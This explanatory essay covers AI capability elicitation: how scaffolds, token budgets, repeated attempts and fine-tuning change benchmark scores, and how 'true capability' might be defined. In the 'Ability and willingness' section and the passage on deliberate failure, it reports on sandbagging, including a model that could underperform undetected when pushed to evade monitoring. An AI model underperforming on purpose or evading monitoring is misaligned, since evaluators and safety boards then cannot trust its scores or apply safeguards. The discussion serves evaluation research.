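# Do AI capability estimates rise steadily to a model's true capability as elicitation effort grows?

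## What is capability elicitation, and why can too little of it mislead?

Capability elicitation is the work of getting an AI model's best performance on a task after its training has ended. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code or operate a computer. Their performance depends on the set-up around them. A model that fails a programming problem when it must reply with a single line may solve it once it can write out its reasoning, run its code and try again. Evaluators, who test models for useful or dangerous abilities, therefore put staff time, computing power and training data into the set-up, and these resources make up the elicitation effort. If evaluators put in too little, they can report that a model lacks an ability that ordinary or malicious users will later find.

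### From a task to a release decision

To evaluate an ability, such as finding security flaws in software, evaluators write or borrow tasks that stand in for it. They then set the conditions: which version of the model to test, which tools it can use, how many attempts it gets, and how many tokens (words or parts of words) it may read and write in each attempt, known as the token budget. A program or a judge marks each attempt, and the evaluators average the marks into a score. The score therefore depends on these conditions as well as on the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, calls a capability claim that doesn't state the elicitation behind it "just a claim about a testing configuration".

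Companies run these tests partly to decide whether they can safely release a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes in words two levels of danger, "High" and "Critical", for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can carry out whole cyber operations by itself against reasonably well-defended targets. No test measures that directly, so OpenAI picks automated tests as stand-ins and sets an "indicative threshold" for each in advance, which is a score at which the model may have reached the level. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has reached the level or ask for a closer study, such as probing by human experts or laboratory trials. A model at the High level needs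 safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level needs them even during development.

If the scores stay under the indicative thresholds, the group may recommend nothing further, and a model with an undetected skill is then released without the matching safeguards. To make this less likely, OpenAI tests with the most capable settings, the best scaffolds it can get and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Even so, it treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. Some evaluators also add a safety margin for ability the test may have missed.

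OpenAI applied the procedure to Astra, a model it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that early results were too strong to rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and the company paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its newest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the evidence about Astra and a separate security incident.

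By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that Astra had seen the test material in training, which evaluators call contamination, so they built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better than its predecessor on that test too.

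Other developers have similar rules. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tied required safeguards to levels of capability in the first version of its policy. It changed the policy substantially in February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that such company frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

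### The main kinds of elicitation

Prompting, or changing the model's instructions, is the kind of elicitation that takes the least effort. An evaluator might tell the model to break a problem into parts before it answers.

The next step up in effort is to give the model tools. A language model converting a large number into binary by writing out the digits will often make mistakes, whereas one with access to Python can run a line of code and copy the result. To use tools over many steps, the model needs a scaffold, a program that passes its commands to the computer, returns the output and manages its memory. When the record of a long task grows too long for the model to read at once, scaffolds commonly replace the older part with a summary written by the model.

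Evaluators can also keep the set-up the same and give the model longer attempts or more of them. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the budget on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million, and put no limit on how many answers the models could submit. The average score across six models rose by about 12 percentage points between those two budgets. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a low score at a small budget may reflect the set-up more than the model.

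Fine-tuning is the most extensive form of elicitation because it changes the model itself, through a further and usually short round of training. For example, if a model keeps getting a tool's command format wrong, an evaluator can train it on correct commands. Whether evaluators should fine-tune a model depends on who will have it. OpenAI says that if a developer plans to publish a model's weights (the numbers set during training), evaluators should fine-tune the model first, because anyone will be able to do so after release.

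*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research estimating that elicitation techniques can improve a model's performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. With a better prompt and a few tools, a user may gain in an afternoon roughly what they would get by switching to a much more expensive model.

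### Ability and willingness

A model may have a skill and not show it. The familiar reason is that developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. Capability tests on a model that refuses this often would mostly measure its refusals. OpenAI therefore reported Astra's cybersecurity results under the access it gives to people doing defensive security work, not under the default settings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a related remedy, "helpful-only" versions of a model without the trained refusals, and judges that most risk evaluations still lean towards underestimating the worst case.

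Sandbagging is when a model performs differently in an evaluation than it would in real use, for instance by failing on purpose. It is harder to spot than a refusal, which is plain to anyone who reads the transcript, because a deliberate failure can look just like a genuine one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This shows that the model is able to sandbag, but it is not evidence that the model does so unprompted.

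### The Project Naptime case

An episode from 2024 shows how far a score can move while the model stays the same. That April, Meta released a set of security tests called *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024). Some of the tasks concern buffer overflows, in which a program accepts more input than its allotted memory can hold and the excess overwrites neighbouring data. The model reads a short, randomly generated program and proposes an input. It scores 0.5 if the input changes a certain neighbouring value at all, and 1.0 if it changes the value to what the task demands. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that the models available then were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

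Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, argued that the test was unrealistically hard because the model received an entire source file and had to return only the answer, with no room for reasoning. They built Naptime, a scaffold with a code browser, Python, a debugger, up to 16 steps per attempt and an automatic check of each solution. They used it to test two of the models from Meta's paper, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and two Google Gemini models that the paper had not covered. They also reran the original prompt for comparison. The table gives the models' average scores on the buffer overflow tasks.

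| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe this as a model exploiting 5% of the vulnerabilities at first, then 71% in one attempt and 100% in several. The numbers match the source, but they are average scores, not shares of tasks. Because partial success earns half marks, 0.05 could mean complete success on one task in twenty or partial success on one in ten. In the rerun of the original prompt, every success was partial, so GPT-4 Turbo solved nothing completely even with 20 attempts. An average of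 0.71 fits any share of complete solutions between 42% and 71%. The 1.00, which GPT-4 Turbo had already reached by ten attempts, can only mean complete success on every task.

The jump from 5% to 100% also reflects two changes, a new scaffold and more attempts. With the number of attempts held fixed, the scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.02 to 0.71 with one attempt and from 0.12 to 1.00 with ten, so most of the gain came from the scaffold. It is unclear which part of the scaffold mattered most, because the tools, the room for reasoning and the extra steps were all introduced at once. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly improved. The weaker models struggled partly because the prompt never said they had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72 with 20 attempts.

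These results are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The tasks were small artificial programs, and Glazunov and Brand thought that models needed substantial progress before they could help much in daily security work. Willison recounts in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that later in 2024 Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, found a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a real database program. By 2026 evaluators were testing models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities but did not solve most of the medium and hard challenges.

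### Three claims inside one idea

Naptime may suggest that adding elicitation steadily raises the estimate to a model's true capability. That idea combines three separate claims: that scores never fall as effort grows, that they settle, and that they settle at the right value. "True capability" also needs defining, since a state agency can get more out of a model than a hobbyist can. Even a clear definition leaves open whether anyone would know when the estimate had reached it.

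Scores sometimes fall with more elicitation. Glazunov and Brand also ran a group of tests on a wider range of memory errors. With one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 0.27 on these tests under the simple prompt and 0.22 in Naptime. The gap is small and reported without error bars, but a fall is plausible because the model has to get a whole chain of tool calls right in the richer environment. With ten attempts, it averaged 0.32 under the simple prompt and 0.51 in Naptime. An evaluator can avoid falls by reporting the best-so-far estimate, which is the highest score from any method tried so far, but this estimate never falls only because it leaves out lower results.

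Scores can also level off, at least for a while. On the same tests, GPT-4 Turbo with the simple prompt reached 0.32 after ten attempts and was still at 0.32 after twenty. Someone who had only that set-up could reasonably have concluded that the score had plateaued and stopped testing.

They would have stopped too low, because the same model reached 0.55 with twenty attempts in Naptime. The plateau was a result of the simple prompt. McFadyen and colleagues likewise read their own flat curves as properties of the protocol that do not rule out larger gains with other scaffolds or tools. Estimates can also be too high. GPT-4 Turbo first scored 0.76 on the memory tests in Naptime, but its score dropped to 0.55 after Glazunov and Brand removed an accidental, much easier way to crash some of the programs.

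Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation is optimal, so evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's ability but never upper bounds. They consider misuse by people an easier case, because evaluators only need to be better at elicitation than the people who would misuse the model, and don't have to find everything it can do. Developers still need evidence that their elicitation meets this standard, and they do not always provide it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one company's framework that lists prompting, fine-tuning and tools as ways to avoid underestimating a model, and found no empirical argument that these would match the efforts of a likely attacker.

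## What is "true capability", and must estimates climb towards it?

Evaluators who say a test underestimates a model have a higher figure in mind, but they don't all mean the same one. It might be the performance customers will get from the product, the performance a criminal group could get from stolen weights, or the best performance anyone could ever get by any means. Whether estimates climb towards "true capability" depends on which of these the phrase refers to.

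### The targets that evaluators use

The narrowest definition of true capability is what the model can do exactly as released, with its default instructions, tools and filters. This suits a company that wants to know how well its customer service chatbot will answer, because customers can change little except the wording of their questions. It is a poor guide to misuse, for reasons that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave in guidelines from March 2024. Outsiders might fine-tune published or stolen weights. Users can try many prompts and tools, and it is hard to set an upper limit on what these might achieve. A developer could also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in a test while leaving most of the skill intact.

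METR therefore asks what a model could do "with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", meaning improvements made after its main training. Evaluators don't have to make all of these improvements. They do some basic fine-tuning and scaffolding, then read the failed attempts and sort the failures by how easy they would be to fix. A "spurious" failure is one that a small, general fix would remove, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the task instructions. Evaluators may fix it even during the final measurement, or count the attempt as a success. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, for example when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. It still counts as a failure unless evaluators fixed it beforehand using a separate development set of practice tasks. METR also recognises that a fix for one task may harm performance on others. For example, an agent that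 checks every step may avoid mistakes on one task but run out of tokens on another.

The resulting score is partly a forecast, because it can give credit for failed attempts. Its accuracy depends on whether the evaluators sorted the failures correctly. METR described its categories as reasoned guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment, and proposed checking the forecast afterwards by asking another team to beat the score.

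In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) aim to estimate the score a model would reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. They admit that this is hard to apply, because there is always another way to raise a score and so no clear point at which to stop. One cautious rule would be to put in more effort than the attacker, after allowing for the quality of the work. They think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of safety effort, and they leave the right amount open.

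A target of this kind also needs a description of the attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a company framework that matches elicitation resources to those of the actors in each threat model. The review gave the framework 75% for justifying its elicitation methods and asked for the resources it assumed attackers would have and the amount of compute the company used for fine-tuning. Without these details, two evaluators could follow the same framework and aim for quite different scores.

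McFadyen and colleagues at AISI recommend reporting capability as a function of the compute a model uses during the test, rather than choosing a single actor. The low end of the curve shows what people with few resources could get from the model, and the high end shows what well-resourced people could get, so a reader worried about a particular attacker can look up the relevant point. The curve is still specific to one scaffold and one set of rules, including whether the model learns that an answer was wrong and whether it spends its tokens on one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues count these rules as part of the measurement's definition.

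Another approach, from psychological testing, treats capability as a latent property, meaning one that can't be observed directly. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes this property as explaining and predicting success across tasks. Evaluators rate how demanding each task is, then estimate the model's level from how its success rate changes with those demands. The estimate can then predict results on untried tasks. But the success rates depend on the set-up used to test the model, so weak elicitation lowers the inferred level just as it lowers a raw score. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) argues more generally that what counts as AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales chosen.

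### Why "the best score under any elicitation" breaks down

One could avoid these choices by defining true capability as the best score under any elicitation. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar idea, which they call the orthodox analysis. On that view, a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under at least some conditions. They suggest that most people in machine learning work with this conception.

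But a high score can come from the conditions rather than the model's own ability. A scaffold might contain the answer key and print the right answer whatever the model writes. Fine-tuning can teach a model a skill it never had if the evaluator supplies enough examples, and the score then reflects the training data more than the original model. Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned version as a new model, because they see no difference in kind between fine-tuning and training a model that starts from the old weights.

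Unlimited attempts cause a similar problem. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the correct answer is one particular string of ten, each attempt has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of being right, which is negligible in practice but above zero. With unlimited attempts and a checker that keeps the correct one, UNIFORM is practically certain to solve this task and any other with an answer of fixed length, so it can do almost everything by the "any elicitation" definition.

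Limiting computation alone does not solve the problem, because information in the set-up can replace computation. In an example from Sunehag's *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a system must find the one string of *n* bits that a checking program accepts, and it tries candidates in a fixed order. If *n* = 20 and the accepted string is last in that order, the system makes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 tests without a hint. Each correct bit in the prompt halves the search, so a ten-bit hint leaves 1,024 tests and a twenty-bit hint leaves one. The system performs far better with the long hint, although nothing inside it has changed. Sunehag therefore compares systems at each limit on computation while holding the input length fixed.

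He also points out that evaluators must decide what counts as the system. A prompt written by the scaffold is part of the system's own work if the system is the whole workflow, but outside help if the system is the model alone. Both choices are reasonable, but a score under one does not estimate capability under the other.

True capability is therefore usefully defined as the highest average score that a given system can reach within stated limits on methods and resources. The resources include compute, staff time and training data, and the limits on methods include a rule on how much of the answer the set-up may supply. Testing the model as released permits only one method. Google DeepMind's target permits whatever a motivated attacker would use, and AISI's curve fixes the protocol and varies the compute. "The best score under any elicitation" sets no limits, so we learn very little about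 the model from it.

### Success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin propose a different fix, which is roughly that a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed under some conditions when it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites this definition to explain what such evaluations measure.

An output counts as an attempt at a task if aiming at that task is the best explanation of the output, so a model can try, in this sense, without having a mind. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing this by changing the prompt. The output should change if and only if the change matters to the task. Suppose a prompt tells the model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct. But it still answers 57 when the sum is changed to 24 + 34, so it was following the instruction and not adding. The evaluator discards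 such outputs and looks at how often the model succeeds on the rest, under several set-ups.

This test correctly rules out a stored answer key as a capability, because changing the numbers in a problem makes the stored answer wrong. It also explains why a refusal is weak evidence of inability. Harding and Sharadin argue that safety training mostly changes how often a model attempts harmful tasks, and largely preserves its success rate when it does attempt them. They similarly distinguish worked examples, which can show the model which task to attempt, from requests for step-by-step reasoning, which make an attempt more likely to succeed.

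The test works less well on a scaffold that contains a general method. Suppose a scaffold sends each chess position to a chess engine and prints the engine's move. The output changes with the position and stays the same when the evaluator rewords the request, so the scaffolded model passes the test, although the engine supplies all the skill. Harding and Sharadin answer that sufficiently complex scaffolding makes a new model. That may be right, but it depends on what counts as the system, which the idea of trying does not determine.

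Deliberate failure is a harder case. A model might work out every sum correctly and then add one to each answer. Its answers change when the numbers change and stay the same when the question is reworded, so under the prompt test they count as sincere attempts at addition. Because they are all wrong, the evaluator concludes that the model cannot add. Harding and Sharadin concede that behaviour alone cannot always show which aim best explains an output, and that evaluators may have to examine the model's internal workings.

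An old objection from the philosophy of ability also applies. Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could ever get a model to attempt hate speech. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it has the ability. Harding and Sharadin consider an amendment requiring that the action be practically available to the model. They interpret availability as the probability that the model produces the action. How large that probability must be depends on how many attempts someone can make, so the definition again depends on resources.

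Their account is therefore most useful for deciding which successes and failures count. It gives evaluators a reason to throw out successes that came from the answer key and to look further after a refusal, but no standard for how much elicitation is enough. Harding and Sharadin do suggest one way to measure how difficult a skill is to bring out, which is by the amount of fine-tuning compute it takes. If very little is enough, they take that as indirect evidence that the original model already had the skill.

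### When the best score cannot fall

Let *s*(*m*) be the true score of method *m*, meaning the average score, from 0 to 1, that the model would get with that method over endless repetitions of the same tasks. An evaluator starts with a set of methods M₁, then moves to a larger set M₂ that contains everything in M₁, then to M₃ and so on. Let Vₙ be the highest true score of any method in Mₙ.

The method that gave V₁ is still available in M₂, so V₂ cannot be lower than V₁, and the same holds at every later step. A sequence that never falls and never exceeds 1 must converge to some limit V, by the monotone convergence theorem. (If a set has infinitely many methods and no highest score, Vₙ is the least number that no score in the set exceeds, and the argument still works.) The popular picture is therefore partly correct, because the best true score over a growing collection of methods never falls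 and approaches a limit.

The estimate settles at the best score that the searched methods can reach. Suppose an evaluator tries more and more prompts but never gives the model a debugger. If the best prompt scores 0.45 and an attacker with a debugger would get 0.80, the estimates converge to 0.45, which is 0.35 below the target, however many prompts the evaluator tries. The limit can also be above the target, for instance if the evaluator tells the model whether each answer is correct and no attacker could do so. The limit equals the target if the search uses only methods the attacker could use and gets arbitrarily close to the best of them, but no theorem guarantees that a search will do this.

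The theorem also doesn't establish how long convergence takes. The best score could be 0.30 for the first hundred methods and 0.90 from the 101st onwards, and every condition of the proof would still hold. An evaluator needs a further assumption about how often good methods turn up to treat a long flat stretch as evidence that the search is nearly over.

Sunehag's framework gives a formal counterpart to Barnett and Thiergart's point that evaluations set only lower bounds on ability. One successful run shows that a task needs at most a certain amount of work, but showing that it needs at least that much requires an argument about every permitted input.

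The guarantee applies to the collection as a whole, so a single new method can score lower than the old one. If a team replaces its scaffold and reports only the new result, its sets are no longer nested and the reported score can fall. Splitting a fixed budget into ten short attempts also breaks the nesting, because the short attempts do not include the one long attempt. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, McFadyen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved fewer problems when the largest budget was split across ten attempts than when it was all used in one.

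The argument also concerns true scores, but evaluators see only noisy measurements, and the highest of several such measurements tends to be too high.

A capability estimate can depend heavily on whether it uses the best single method for all tasks or the best method for each task. Suppose method A solves the first fifty of a hundred tasks and method B solves the other fifty. The best single method scores 50%, but taking the better method for each task gives 100%. Someone who can recognise a correct result could achieve that 100% by running both methods on every task, at their combined cost, but someone who can't would do no better than 50% on average by guessing between the two answers. Anyone reporting a best-so-far estimate should state whether the best method was chosen overall or for each task.

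### The cumulative success curve

A curve over compute can also be certain to rise because of how evaluators draw it. The cumulative success curve shows the share of attempts that have succeeded by the time the model has used a given number of tokens. In the version that McFadyen and colleagues use, attempt *i* has a final credited score *s*ᵢ. On a task that is simply right or wrong, *s*ᵢ is 1 if any submitted answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens the attempt had used when it first reached that score. The attempt's own curve is

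Sᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if κᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise,

and the full curve is the average of Sᵢ(*t*) over all attempts.

Suppose an evaluator runs five attempts of up to 5 million tokens each. One succeeds after 100,000 tokens, one after 1 million, one after 4 million, and two never succeed. The curve of success rate against tokens starts at zero, steps up to 20%, 40% and 60%, and stays there. It cannot go down, because an attempt that has succeeded by 1 million tokens still counts as a success at 2 million, whatever the model does afterwards. If the model submitted a wrong answer at 2 million tokens in one of the two attempts that had already succeeded, the curve would still be at 40%, whereas grading the latest answer would lower it to 20%.

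Models sometimes abandon correct answers. McFadyen and colleagues tried grading only the first or only the last submission in runs where the model got no feedback on whether its answers were right. Either rule lowered the share of tasks solved on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. There was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, because models kept correct answers once they had found them.

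The right scoring rule for an evaluation depends on who can recognise success. A hacker finds out at once whether an exploit works, so it is realistic to count any successful attempt. A patient who receives four different answers to a medical question can't check them this way, so the last answer may better predict what they will believe. McFadyen and colleagues suggest, based on a small pilot, that having a language model choose among the submissions can recover much of the lost score on some benchmarks.

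A cumulative curve from long runs also differs from a series of separate tests, each with its own token limit. Its value at 64,000 tokens shows how many of the long attempts had succeeded by then. A model told it had only 64,000 tokens might use them differently and score higher or lower.

### What repeated attempts add

The other common curve plots success against the number of attempts. Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds, known as pass@k, is therefore

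pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.02, fifty attempts all fail with probability 0.98⁵⁰, about 0.36, so at least one succeeds about 64% of the time. After *k* attempts, one more adds *p*(1 − *p*)ᵏ to the probability of at least one success. That increase is never negative and shrinks as *k* grows, so the probability rises more and more slowly and approaches 100% for any *p* above zero.

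The formula also gives the number of attempts needed to reach a given chance of success. Sunehag compares two states of a model that succeed on a task 10% and 40% of the time. For a 90% chance of at least one success, the weaker one needs 22 attempts and the stronger one needs five. With *p* = 0.02, it takes 114 attempts.

A benchmark contains many tasks with different values of *p*. The table shows what happens to the average in two cases. In both, half the tasks have *p* = 0.02. The other half have *p* = 0 in the first case and *p* = 0.0001 in the second.

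| Attempts per task | All tasks at 0.02 | Half at 0.02, half at 0 | Half at 0.02, half at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 31.8% | 32.0% |
| 200 | 98.2% | 49.1% | 50.1% |
| 500 | 100.0% | 50.0% | 52.4% |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 50.0% | 81.6% |

When half the tasks are impossible, the average levels off at 50% and further attempts won't raise it. The last column looks almost the same up to 200 attempts, so an evaluator who stopped there could easily report a plateau at 50%. With more attempts, however, the average in that column keeps rising and would eventually reach 100%.

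No finite test can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so *n* failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any *p* up to about 3/*n*. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which studies how reasoning emerges in reinforcement learning, applies this rule to 128 attempts and gets an upper limit of 2.3%. At that limit, fifty new attempts would succeed at least once about 69% of the time. The paper nevertheless classes tasks with no success in 128 attempts as effectively impossible for the model. That is a reasonable convention for studying how skills develop, but it would be risky for someone worried about an attacker who can make ten thousand attempts.

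The table also shows why evaluators should apply the formula to each task before averaging the results. In the case with impossible tasks, the average probability is 0.01. Putting that number into the formula for 500 attempts gives 99.3%, but the correct figure is 50%.

Even a true success rate of zero applies only to the model with that particular set-up, so changing the tools may produce successes that more attempts never would.

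### Separating the model from the scoring rule

Any model will produce a pass@k curve that never falls, and so will a program that guesses at random. On four-option multiple-choice questions, a random guesser scores 25% with one attempt and, if each guess is independent, 94% with ten. McFadyen and colleagues, who allow up to 999 submissions in one attempt, exclude multiple-choice questions from their runs on Humanity's Last Exam.

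The curve rises and eventually levels off because the rule keeps every success, so neither feature is evidence that the estimate is approaching the model's true capability. The model affects how high the curve goes, how few attempts or tokens it takes to get there, and how far it stays above a random guesser's curve. Comparing results under the first-answer, last-answer and any-answer rules also helps, since a large gap means that much of the score depends on someone else picking out the right answer.

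Some evaluators add a reliability requirement so that lucky successes don't count. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, count a task as within a model's reach only if the model succeeds in at least two of five separate attempts. A task with a success rate of *p* = 0.02 per attempt would meet that standard only about 0.4% of the time, although the model would probably solve it at least once in fifty attempts. The stricter rule makes sense for a tool that people will rely on every day, but it could cause evaluators to miss a model's ability to carry out an attack that needs to work only once. Harding and Sharadin let the required reliability vary with the ability, and note that for some harmful abilities a single situation in which the model succeeds may be enough to cause concern.

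## What happens to scores when models may spend more compute?

Raising the token budget is the simplest way to put more effort into elicitation, since the evaluator only has to change a limit and pay for the extra tokens. For years it made little difference. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post, AISI and Irregular write that older models lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from mistakes and soon stopped making progress, so a larger budget mostly prolonged failed attempts. They report that this changed in about November 2025, and that recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than cyber evaluations usually allowed.

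The cumulative success curve cannot fall as the compute budget grows, but experiments can show how far it rises, on which tasks, and whether it has levelled off at the largest budget tested.

### Seven benchmarks at larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks. Three were successive releases from Anthropic's Claude Opus line and three were successive releases from OpenAI's GPT-5 line, dating from May 2025 to March 2026. Results that AISI had already collected on two cyber benchmarks brought the total to 12 models. The newest is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026. All 12 are older than Astra.

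Each model had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on the five main benchmarks, and up to 100 million on the cyber benchmarks. Once an attempt's record passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold summarised the older part. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but a second model acting as judge ended the attempt if three or more submissions in a row were equivalent.

On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at every task. In five attempts, the model received feedback on whether each submission was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one. In the other five, it received only a message that its answer had been saved. McFadyen and colleagues kept the scaffold plain because they wanted a lower bound on what simple, general methods can elicit.

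These budgets are large partly because they count everything the model reads as well as what it writes, and an agent rereads its record before every action. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, use about 16 million tokens, or about 64,000 per turn.

They measured each gain from a usual budget. Published tests often limit minutes or turns instead of tokens, so for the two software benchmarks they checked how many tokens their own runs had used by the time such a limit would have applied. Where published limits varied, they started from the most generous. The last column of the table gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

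| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Largest budget | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

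On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the score rose by only 1.3 points, but the compute budget grew by little more than a third. Per tenfold increase in budget, the score was rising faster than on Humanity's Last Exam, so the small gain doesn't mean it had almost levelled off. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget 625 times the usual one added almost nothing.

The two large gains also varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues report gains of 11.7 ± 11.0 points on FrontierMath and 11.9 ± 10.4 on Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath result is less reliable because it rests on only 12 tasks. With six models making ten attempts at each task, the gain amounts to 84 extra successes in 720 attempts, and one or two unusual problems could account for much of it. McFadyen and colleagues add that the newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

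### The 25% gain on software tasks

AISI's later post *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) appears to contradict the table. It reports a gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens, while the table shows gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points.

Most of the disagreement comes from different starting budgets. The table's figure for TerminalBench starts at 7.3 million tokens, so it leaves out any gains between 1 million and 7.3 million. On SWE-Bench Pro, the July post's entire range is below the table's starting point of 16 million tokens.

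The unit probably differs as well. AISI doesn't say whether its 25% gain for software is relative or in percentage points, but the gain of about 22% that it gives in the same passage for mathematics and academic questions seems to be relative. The average FrontierMath score rose from about 51% at 1 million tokens to 62.5% at 10 million, a relative increase of 23%. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose only 12 points even when measured from 64,000 tokens, so they can't have risen 22 points from 1 million. If the software figure is also relative, it means a gain of about 13 points, since both benchmarks ended at around two thirds of tasks solved.

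Testing at 1 million tokens would therefore have underestimated these models on software work by a fair margin, while testing at the most generous published limits would have underestimated them very little. Readers often can't tell which kind of test produced a published score. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that reported results on these seven benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

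### Which curves were still rising

McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if, at the largest token budget, its score was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving on AISI's suite of 71 short cyber tasks at 50 million.

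On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Opus 4.6 was still improving at 5 million tokens, though no model had levelled off before the usual 64,000. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern, and on HealthBench every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

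Some of these plateaus may reflect how the attempts ended more than what the model could do. Without feedback, an attempt could end only when the tokens ran out or when the judge decided the model was repeating itself. Repetition ended every attempt on HealthBench, 98% on Humanity's Last Exam, 94% on FrontierMath and 92% on SWE-Bench Pro. Most attempts on these benchmarks never came near the token limit, and a limit ten times higher would have changed nothing. On TerminalBench, by contrast, 34% of attempts ran out of tokens, and it is also the main benchmark on which every model was still gaining.

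A model can use far fewer tokens than the evaluator allows. Once it has settled on an answer, a larger budget has no effect unless something prompts it to recheck.

### What feedback adds

Models can score higher when they are told that an answer is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models' first submissions were right about 24% of the time. Further submissions without feedback raised the share of attempts with at least one correct answer to about 33%. When the models learned whether each answer was correct, the share reached about 50%.

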